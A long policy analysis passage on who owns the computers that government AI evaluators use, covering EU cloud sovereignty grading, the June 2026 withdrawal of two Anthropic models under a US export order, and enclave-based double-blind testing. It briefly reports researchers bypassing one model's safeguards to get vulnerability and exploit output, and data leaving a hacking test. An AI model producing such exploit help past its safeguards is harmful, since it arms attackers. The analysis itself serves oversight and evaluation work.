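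The sixth contract is for the software on which the Office will test AI agents, and it includes "Cloud infrastructure support". The notice does not name a cloud provider or set a number of GPUs. It also does not specify whether the Commission or the contractor would hold the cloud account, which would determine who could move the tests if the provider suspended service.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced in February that it would lead the three-year contract on weapons risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI, 2026). Its partners include SecureBio, which assesses biological threats and had already won a contract from CAISI, according to SecureBio (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on the risks to society. FAR.AI's announcement covers risk models, attempts to break safeguards and regular briefings, but not the computers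 its staff will use. If the contractors use their own cloud accounts, the Commission could depend on a cloud company with which it has no contract.

The six contracts are worth about €9 million in total, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). If compute took the same share as in the Institute for Progress's estimates for CAISI, it would come to

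€9 million × 8% ÷ 1.18 ≈ €610,000.

At €4 per GPU-hour, that buys about 150,000 GPU-hours, or six GPUs running continuously for three years. This would pay for a good number of tests on open-weight models but very little training. The Office may have other money for computing. The Commission does not appear to have published what hardware the Office uses or who owns it.

The rules for outside experts could affect whose computers they use. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build models, so on a literal reading an ordinary cloud account with one of them is a contract with a developer. An organisation running its tests on donated Amazon credits would have a closer tie. The Commission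 must weigh these links but need not exclude experts over them. It would probably accept an ordinary commercial account, since excluding everyone who has one would leave few experts. The regulation requires no similar check on the company that supplies the Commission's own computers.

A larger testing operation is due in 2027. Alongside its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, the European Commission promised a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity that would cover cybersecurity and support the AI Office. The call would be a good place to specify who must own the machines, because changing the platform later would cost much more.

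### The supercomputers Europe already has

Europe owns far more public hardware than its evaluators are likely to need. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU runs with member states and other European countries, buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, the same type used in Isambard-AI. Running a model with a trillion weights would take 16 of them, less than 0.1% of the machine. LUMI, in Finland, uses AMD's chips, so the network does not depend entirely on Nvidia. An evaluator could also check one host's results by repeating a test in another country.

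By April 2026 the EU had 19 AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with expert help for AI users, and 13 smaller "antennas" that give other regions access to them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* describes the factories as a service for researchers and start-ups. It does not mention government evaluators, so it is unclear whether the AI Office or its contractors have reserved computing time like that which Britain promised AISI. Without a reservation, the Office could face the same timing problem as a British evaluator that applied through Isambard-AI's public routes.

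Security could be a bigger obstacle than capacity. A developer ordered to hand over its weights would have good reason to object to putting them on a research machine with thousands of users. The Commission would have a much stronger case if it had already secured part of a machine against theft of the weights. Open-weight models don't need this protection, so the Office could start with them.

In July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking invited groups of organisations to bid to build much larger sites called AI Gigafactories (*Tender Specifications*, 2026). Reserving computing time for evaluators is easier before a site is built than after other users have taken its capacity. But a gigafactory may be only partly public, and the Office would need to know whether any company in the winning group had a stake in an AI developer.

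### How the Commission grades a rented cloud

An evaluator that rents computing could adopt the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which the Commission designed to measure how far foreign companies and governments control a cloud service. The Commission rates a service from level 0 to level 4 on each of eight objectives. At level 0, a company outside the EU controls the service exclusively under foreign law. At level 1, EU law applies formally but is hard to enforce. Level 2 requires EU law to apply in practice, although the service may still depend heavily on foreign technology. At level 3, foreign control is marginal, and at level 4 there is none.

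A service's overall level is the lowest of its eight levels. The Commission also calculates a weighted score, but uses it only to rank services that have reached the minimum level. Without that minimum, a service could make up for a serious weakness with good marks elsewhere. For example, the legal objective carries 10% of the weight, so a service with no points for it and full marks for everything else would still score 90%.

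Suppose an evaluator rents GPUs in Frankfurt from an American cloud company on standard terms, stores its data only in Germany and encrypts its files with its own keys. The third column below summarises what level 2 requires, based on the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*. The last column is an estimate for this example, not a grade from the Commission.

| Objective | Weight | Main requirements for level 2 | Likely level in Frankfurt |
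|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and ownership | 15% | The provider's organisation is autonomous, and the service continues if it loses access to the underlying technology | 1, because the American parent company makes the decisions |
| Law | 10% | Separate legal entities, with limited exposure to foreign export controls | 1, because the parent must obey American law |
| Data and AI | 10% | The customer controls encryption, location and deletion, and can see the logs | 2 |
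| Operations | 15% | Local staff run and document the service, and alternatives exist | 1 or 2, depending on how much American staff do |
| Supply chain | 20% | Most suppliers are documented, and the critical ones are open to audit | 2, if the provider allows audits |
| Technology | 15% | The services work at least partly with other systems | 2 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Basic certified security, local operations and outside audits | 2 |
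| Environment | 5% | A documented approach | 2 or higher |

The overall level would be 1, even though the evaluator has done most of what a careful customer can do. The American CLOUD Act can require American companies to hand over data they control, including data stored abroad. The evaluator's own encryption keys would protect its stored files, but a server normally has to decrypt the questions and scoring rules to use them. The parent company could also shut down the Frankfurt site, by choice or on the American government's orders. One of the framework's criteria is whether a provider could keep operating securely after such an order.

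The Commission wrote the framework for a tender that required at least level 2, and it would have rejected this service. The tender was for cloud services for EU institutions and agencies, so the AI Office may be able to use the winning providers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Cloud providers see EU Commission set out its approach to ‘cloud sovereignty’*, noted that the framework applied only to the Commission's own tenders but might be a preview of a wider law on cloud computing.

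Changing the supplier or the contract would change the result. The next table applies the same criteria to three other ways of getting GPUs.

| Arrangement | Likely level | Who could still interrupt a test |
|---|---|---|
| American company's standard European region | 1 | The parent company, or the American government through it |
| Separate European company that runs American cloud software | 2 | The European company at once; the American supplier more slowly, by ending updates |
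| European cloud company with mostly European or open-source software | Up to 3 | The European company |
| EuroHPC supercomputer | Up to 3 | The public owners and the site's operator |

The first three arrangements are all rented, but an evaluator using the third would be in a position more like that of an evaluator using a public supercomputer than that of the one in the Frankfurt example. Neither the third arrangement nor a public supercomputer would reach level 4. The Commission concluded from its tender that this level can't be reached for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

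The framework measures foreign control, not the conflicts of interest an AI evaluator faces. A European cloud company could reach level 3 while owning part of Mistral, the French AI developer. If the AI Office rented that company's machines to test Mistral's models, it would face the same conflict as AISI does when it tests Claude on Amazon's cloud, and a high grade might hide that conflict. An evaluator would have to ask separately whether the provider invests in, sells for or competes with the developer under test.

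Bids for the AI Office's testing contracts closed on 25 August 2025, about two months before the Commission published the framework, so the tender could not have used it. The Commission could still ask the contractor on the sixth contract to grade its cloud service and disclose the provider's stakes in AI developers. It could then require both in the next contract.

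## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, and other times a supplier cut off service

One criterion in the European Commission's framework is whether a cloud service could keep running after a foreign government ordered it to stop. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order of this kind, and Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Even a British evaluator with its own supercomputer would have lost access to both models, because it did not have their weights.

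### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Under American export law, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

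In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), members of Congress understood Lutnick's order to be an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. An evaluator may therefore get no warning of such an order.

The order did not require a worldwide shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic cut off Americans as well because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company's other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

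Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also became unavailable on the major clouds, including AWS, so customers who had bought access through Amazon lost it just as Anthropic's direct customers did. No published account suggests that a cloud company decided on its own to withdraw the models.

### The flaw that Amazon's researchers found

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), he acted after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House.

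Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells its models, so the shutdown presumably cost both companies sales. The episode is some evidence against the fear that a cloud company would hide bad news about a developer it has invested in. But nobody has reported that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn, and its researchers may not have expected it.

Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify the order. When it repeated the work, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but if its comparison is right, the order removed little hacking ability from the world, because Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights and nobody can recall weights once they are published.

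### How service returned

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Lutnick removed the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the three big clouds as quickly as possible.

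In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists three conditions that Anthropic accepted: finding and fixing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government.

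The reporting condition could affect foreign evaluators. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to break the safeguards, and AISI makes such attempts as part of its job. Unless AISI's access agreement prevents it, Anthropic might pass details of a British government test to American officials.

Anthropic also promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, without giving an amount. The gift would do the least harm if CAISI used it to run Claude, which has to run on machines Anthropic chose anyway. Using it to test OpenAI's or Google's models would be worse, because Anthropic would then be supplying the computers used to test its competitors' models.

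### Whether AISI lost access

A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their launch. The shutdown therefore came too late to disrupt those tests. The minister also said that the models were unavailable worldwide, but nobody is recorded as saying whether AISI still had them in the account of the debate in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

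AISI probably lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the withdrawal. The order covered all foreign nationals, and no published account mentions an exemption for AISI. The prime minister's office asked the White House to exempt Britain and learned that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI could have used Fable 5 again from 1 July. The date for Mythos 5 is less clear, because Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June. AISI had the model back by 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a hacking test. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* identifies Mythos 5 as the model whose behaviour AISI reported.

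CAISI, the American evaluator, must have had access to Fable 5 while the public did not, because Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. There is no sign that AISI could check the new safeguards before the model returned.

The order also affected the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In early June, days before the order, ENISA had agreed terms for using Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The order helps explain why ENISA got the model months after Anthropic's first partners.

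AISI suffered a clearer loss in September. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it beforehand, which IT Pro describes as a first for an Anthropic model. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as models the request covered. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation that "they're American companies".

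No report of the September request mentions a licence or a penalty. Anthropic appears to have complied anyway. The administration reversed its position in October, and the British government announced on the 12th that AISI would keep its early access.

For an evaluator, the September hold was worse than the June shutdown, even though it affected far fewer people. A business can wait a few weeks for a model, but AISI's findings are most useful before release, when the developer can still fix a weakness and the government can still warn companies.

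### What Isambard-AI would have saved

Andy Hazell, who works at the University of Bristol centre that operates Isambard-AI, called the shutdown "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". He argued that anyone who rents AI from abroad lets someone else control the off switch. Hazell's centre would benefit from more public spending on supercomputers, but his argument still deserves to be judged on its merits. Besides public computing power, he wants Britain to have specialised chips, datasets, open models and people who can run them.

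Moving AISI's whole platform from AWS to Isambard-AI before 12 June would not have preserved its access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless Anthropic had already installed the weights in Bristol. Lutnick's order did not affect AISI's cloud account or stop anyone from renting GPUs. On AWS, AISI's test code, logs and past results were safe, and it could still test open-weight models and Anthropic's older ones. The same would have been true on Isambard-AI.

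The outcome would be different if the US government ordered American cloud companies to stop serving foreign customers. An evaluator on AWS would lose its platform and the GPUs for its open-weight tests, while one on Isambard-AI could carry on, at least until the machine needed parts or software updates from Nvidia and HPE. The government has issued no such order so far, but the June letter makes one easier to imagine because it shows that the Commerce Department can act against a named company within hours.

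Hazell's argument applies better to businesses that use AI than to an evaluator. A British company that wrote software with Fable 5 could switch to an open-weight model on public hardware and accept somewhat worse results. Hazell gives the example of Lumen Sovereign, a coding model that the British company Cosine is training for customers such as BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems, with delivery planned for late 2026. But AISI cannot find out whether Fable 5 is dangerous by testing Lumen Sovereign. A substitute is useful to AISI only when AISI uses a model as a tool, such as to grade answers or simulate a user.

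A proposal from Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, has the same problem. He told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models either, and that the institute could train a British one for "millions of pounds, not billions". Such a model might keep public services running through another shutdown, but it would not help AISI examine the American models that worry it most.

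Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered a member of parliament who asked how far behind the frontier the country could accept being. An evaluator whose job is to warn about new models can accept almost no lag, whereas a government department might accept six months.

### Leverage instead of ownership

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, drew a conclusion close to Hazell's when the models were withdrawn. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he said another country's decision had cut off everyone in Britain, and that he called for more AI capability at home. But he does not think Britain has to own everything. At London Tech Week that month, he argued that sovereignty means having enough leverage to make one's own choices about important technologies. The government told the Lords that it wants to build technologies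 other countries can't do without, and its five priorities include testing and assurance and new kinds of chip.

Leverage can help a government get permission to use a closed model, which hardware could not do in June. Britain had too little leverage then to win an exemption, but it did better in October. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he gave some of the credit to a recent summit hosted by King Charles. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that the American administration was also softening its stance on AI safety more generally, so British pressure may not have decided the matter. Narayan warned that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

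Britain could try to turn this goodwill into a standing licence that names AISI and applies automatically when the Commerce Department restricts a model. The annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows that the department can exempt organisations by name. In return, Britain could offer CAISI its test results, which the American government has reason to want. Anthropic would need to serve AISI while blocking other foreign users, but it restored Mythos 5 to a limited list of customers within two weeks. A future administration could still cancel the licence, but it would have to do so openly, and AISI would not have to start negotiating on the day of a shutdown.

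### Two cases involving Microsoft

The June order went to a developer. In 2025 there were two reports of Microsoft, a cloud company, cutting off a public body, and they differ in who made the decision.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

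Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed the wider claim that the company had cut off the court, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as an institution. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. These statements are compatible with Khan losing his account, but they leave unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disabled it. In either case, the pressure to disconnect him came from the American government.

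Owning the hardware would have helped the court much more than AISI in June. Email does not depend on model weights held by a single company, so the court could have run its own mail server with open-source software or bought the service from a European company. Its American employees might still have broken the law by maintaining Khan's account. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative developed in Germany.

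In the Israeli case, Microsoft acted without a government order. The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. In September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. It continued to provide other services to the ministry.

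Unit 8200 could have avoided the cut-off by keeping the recordings on its own servers. The Guardian reported that it moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted, which partly protected it. Many people would think Microsoft was right to intervene, and it is not always good for customers to be able to escape their supplier's rules.

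| Case | Who decided | What the customer lost | What would have protected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government for foreign users; Anthropic for Americans | Two closed models | For AISI, an export licence agreed in advance |
| New models withheld from AISI, September 2026 | The US government asked; Anthropic appears to have complied | Testing before release | A lasting agreement between the two governments |
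| International Criminal Court, 2025 | The US government, through sanctions; who disabled the account is unclear | The prosecutor's email account | Email run by the court or a non-American supplier |
| Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | Microsoft, under its own terms | Some storage and AI services | Its own servers, or a copy ready to move |

The Israeli case most closely resembles what could happen to AISI's platform on AWS. An evaluator stores hacking tools, asks models for help with weapons and runs simulated attacks, all of which could appear to break a cloud company's rules. AISI can reduce that risk by getting written permission for its tests and a promise of notice and time to move its data before any suspension.

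Microsoft's investigation also shows how much a supplier can learn without reading a customer's files. Smith said the company had not looked at the ministry's content and had relied on its own business records, including the amount of Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. A supplier could similarly infer from an evaluator's bills when the evaluator is testing a new model and how large the test is, even if every file is encrypted.

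## Testing a model on a machine that neither side can read

A computer normally has to decrypt a file to use it, and the computer's owner can then read it. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features designed to let a processor work on data that the machine's owner cannot see, and to give outsiders evidence of what software the processor is running. An evaluator could then rent a machine from Amazon without showing Amazon its test questions, and a developer could put its weights on a government's machine without handing over a readable copy. If the technique works well enough, it removes some of the reasons for owning hardware.

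Double-blind tests would protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of closed models needs this protection. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give the best account of how to run such tests. They cite a study of 31 models in which, by their reading, about half showed strong evidence of having trained on benchmark data. They know of no outside evaluator that has ever received readable frontier weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret.

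### How an enclave works

Suppose AISI wants to test a new version of Claude with secret questions about biological weapons. AISI, Anthropic or a third party first starts an enclave, an isolated area of a processor and its memory. The machine's ordinary operating system can start and stop the enclave but cannot read its contents.

The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The chip creates a new key when the enclave starts, keeps the key in hardware that no software can read, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to the model's calculations, and the system encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU.

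Encrypted memory does not help if the software inside the enclave secretly sends the questions to someone else. AISI therefore needs proof of what software is running, called attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the system calculates a hash of it. The chip signs a report listing the hashes, using a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. AISI sends a random number with its request, and the signed report must include that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

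AISI then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can compute the expected hashes itself by building the software from public source code, as long as the build always produces exactly the same file. If the hashes all match, AISI releases its questions, or the key to them, over an encrypted channel that ends inside that enclave. Anthropic makes the same checks before it releases the weights.

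Both sides must also approve the code that will run and decide who receives the output. For example, AISI might receive the model's answers, and Anthropic only a total score. Anthropic would have little reason to fear that its weights could leak out of the enclave through the answers. At about four bytes per token, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each come to 20 megabytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, or 50,000 times as much.

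Approving code is difficult when it is also secret. A developer's inference software contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's scoring software may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. OpenMined, the non-profit behind most of this work, has a tool that could let AISI approve software it cannot fully read. Each side can hide parts of its code, and the tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none that can send data over a network.

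### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined has tried this with three evaluators. The table shows what each pilot used.

| Evaluator | Developer | Model | Questions | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2024 | Anthropic | GPT-2, standing in for a secret model | Five rows of a public biology dataset | One type of Nvidia GPU, the H100, on Microsoft's Azure | Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues |
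| AVERI, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused prompts from AILuminate, a private safety benchmark | One H100 on Google Cloud | Trask, Messing and colleagues |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The institute's own private prompts | Google Cloud | Trask, Messing and colleagues |

The 2024 pilot rehearsed the procedure with a model and questions that anyone could already download. AISI's side could also see the model's full design, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. Writing the test and getting both organisations to approve it took the rest.

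The 2026 pilots used a proprietary model and private test prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on independent audits of AI companies, tested Gemini with prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute tried to get the same model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

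AVERI graded the answers alone and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a score for Gemini, so outsiders cannot tell whether hiding the prompts changed the result. A simple follow-up would be to ask the model the same public questions in the enclave and through Google's ordinary service, then compare the answers.

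Trask, Messing and colleagues report a slowdown of under 5%, a figure they took from Nvidia's earlier measurements. They give no dollar cost. At an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour, one H100 costs $96 a day, and a 5% slowdown would add about $5. They found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. An evaluator with two weeks to test a model would need to settle these terms with the developer well in advance.

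### Google's three roles in the 2026 pilots

Google supplied the model, the cloud and part of the proof that the cloud was safe, since its own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI could not rebuild every part of the software to check the hashes, because the build process for Google's operating system uses private signing keys. Some of Gemini's code was also too closely tied to Google's internal software for OpenMined's tool to check it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

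There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts. But an enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not colluding against the evaluator, and the design is weaker when the cloud company is also the developer being tested. The published account is not independent, since half of its 30 authors, including Trask, list Google as an affiliation.

The pilots also didn't show that Google would let its weights run on anyone else's computer. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had argued in 2024 that either side or an outside company could host the enclave, because nobody needs to trust the host. A test of Gemini on a publicly owned machine, with the evaluator itself checking the attestation, would be much better evidence for that claim.

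Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests. These tests are harder to run this way than the questions in the pilots. A hacking test also needs sandboxes. An evaluator could put the sandboxes inside the enclave, but both sides would then have far more software to check. It could instead keep them on its own platform and exchange commands with the model over an encrypted link, but the platform's host might then be able to read the commands.

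Other designs would give evaluators access to more than a model's answers. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed letting them record and alter a model's internal calculations inside an enclave, with controls on what data can leave. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting and worked with Pour Demain, describes this as limited access to the model's internals without a copy of the weights. This design might suit the European AI Office if a developer objected to sending its weights to a research supercomputer.

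### CAISI's agreement

CAISI signed its research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to use PySyft, OpenMined's software, for evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential for reasons such as trade secrets, data protection or national security. CAISI wants to use the findings in voluntary standards, including ones for measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity.

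By early December, NIST had listed no results from the agreement in the centre's news. Nine months is a short time for a project involving lawyers from several organisations, and CAISI might not publish work on national security at all. OpenMined probably has enough money to wait. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of $10.9 million for this line of work from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That is about $5.5 million a year, more than a third of CAISI's estimated budget for 2026.

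CAISI could use a simpler form of the technique without waiting for any developer. When it tests an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, only its own questions are secret, so nobody else would need to approve the code. It could load the model and PortBench, its unpublished programming test, into an enclave on its rented GPUs and check the attestation itself. The cloud company would find it much harder to read the questions, and CAISI would have evidence that nobody had replaced its software.

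### How large a model fits in an enclave

Nobody has published a double-blind test of a current frontier model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was more than a year old when AVERI tested it, and Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. It ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. That is less than a tenth of the weights in a trillion-weight model.

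The hardware can protect larger models than that. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran seven models on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. The largest model had 397 billion weights. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technique is practical, but they compared the same models on the same machine.

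| Work | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference, with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Inference, with standard software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

These differences would matter in a large test. AISI's bigger hacking test could take about four days using ten copies of a model, at the illustrative speed used earlier for Venado. A 3% slowdown would add about three hours, while a 40% slowdown would make the test take almost seven days. An evaluator would therefore need engineers who know how to configure the software, or a host that has already configured it.

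Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the whole machine has

8 × 183 ≈ 1,464 gigabytes.

A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would fit on one machine, with over 400 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. Larger models need several machines, a setup Asad and Grunseid did not measure. They expect protection to be harder when data travels between machines. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that a large cluster could leak information about a model through the timing of its internal messages. Trask, Messing and colleagues call such clusters the next milestone.

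Large companies already trust confidential computing with sensitive data in AI products. WhatsApp uses it to summarise users' messages, and Google Cloud (2026) announced that Apple would run part of its private AI service on Google's machines, with help from Intel and Nvidia. But these services protect users from the host, which is simpler than also protecting two organisations from each other.

### What the cloud company can still do

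Confidential computing partly addresses one of the five ways a supplier could affect an evaluator. It can stop a cloud company from reading questions, answers and scoring rules during a test, but the company can still draw conclusions from the evaluator's bills.

An enclave does nothing to keep the service running. In OpenMined's design, whoever launches the enclave keeps one special power, the ability to switch it off. The cloud company can also close the account or shut down the machine. The American government's order of June 2026 would also have shut down a copy of Fable 5 in a rented enclave if Anthropic had launched the enclave and had to withdraw foreign access.

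Prices and shortages could become slightly worse problems, because an evaluator that needs GPUs with this protection has fewer machines to choose from and a provider could charge extra for them. Switching providers could also be harder. If the evaluator relies on one company's attestation service, as the 2026 pilots relied on Google's, it has to set up and check a new one before it can move. Independent verification software would reduce that work.

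### Trust in the chipmaker

An evaluator that no longer has to trust its cloud company must trust the chipmakers instead. Intel or AMD vouches for the main processor, and Nvidia vouches for the GPU. If one of them lost control of its signing keys, a fake machine could pass the checks. The lowest layers of software on Intel's and AMD's processors are also closed, so evaluators can't rebuild them from source code. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that these layers are identical for every customer, which makes it hard to target one customer with a hidden change. Nvidia owns stakes in AI developers, which gives evaluators some reason to worry about its part in the proof, but a chipmaker caught helping to spy on customers would risk losing far more than any test result is worth.

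The protection can also fail even if its makers are honest. According to SecurityWeek and XCA's *Mior* (2026), researchers published attacks in 2025 and 2026 that can defeat it on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. Some require physical access to the machine, but at least one uses only software. Intel and AMD responded to one of the 2025 attacks with security advisories, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix.

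That attack requires physical access, so it is a much greater concern for an evaluator worried about its cloud company, whose staff can walk up to the server, than for a customer worried about distant hackers. A developer would have the same worry about weights on a government's machine. Both would still need ordinary safeguards, such as locked rooms, access records and contracts with penalties.

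Attestation shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) connects this weakness to Europe's hopes of using attestation for sovereign clouds. Attestation also covers only what the system measures. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited WhatsApp's service, advised developers in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) never to trust data that the system has not measured. A small evaluator may lack staff who can do such an audit and would have to pay for one.

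### Enclaves on public machines

The technique may be most useful to an evaluator on state-owned hardware. State ownership alone gives a developer no reason to hand over its weights, but an enclave could, because the developer would not have to trust the university or agency that runs the machine. The evaluator could also let the developer check the attestation without showing it the test questions.

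Isambard-AI may not be able to offer this. OpenMined's 2024 pilot and AVERI's test both relied on protections in AMD or Intel processors, while the main processor in Bristol's GH200 chips is Nvidia's own. The university would have to find out whether these chips can provide equivalent protection and attestation. In a call for information titled *Secure AI infrastructure*, the British government listed verifiable confidential computing among the areas where it wants advances. It could require the feature when buying the mixed-chip supercomputer due to open in 2028. The new inference chips from small British companies would need it too, because a model's secrecy depends on the least protected chip it runs on.
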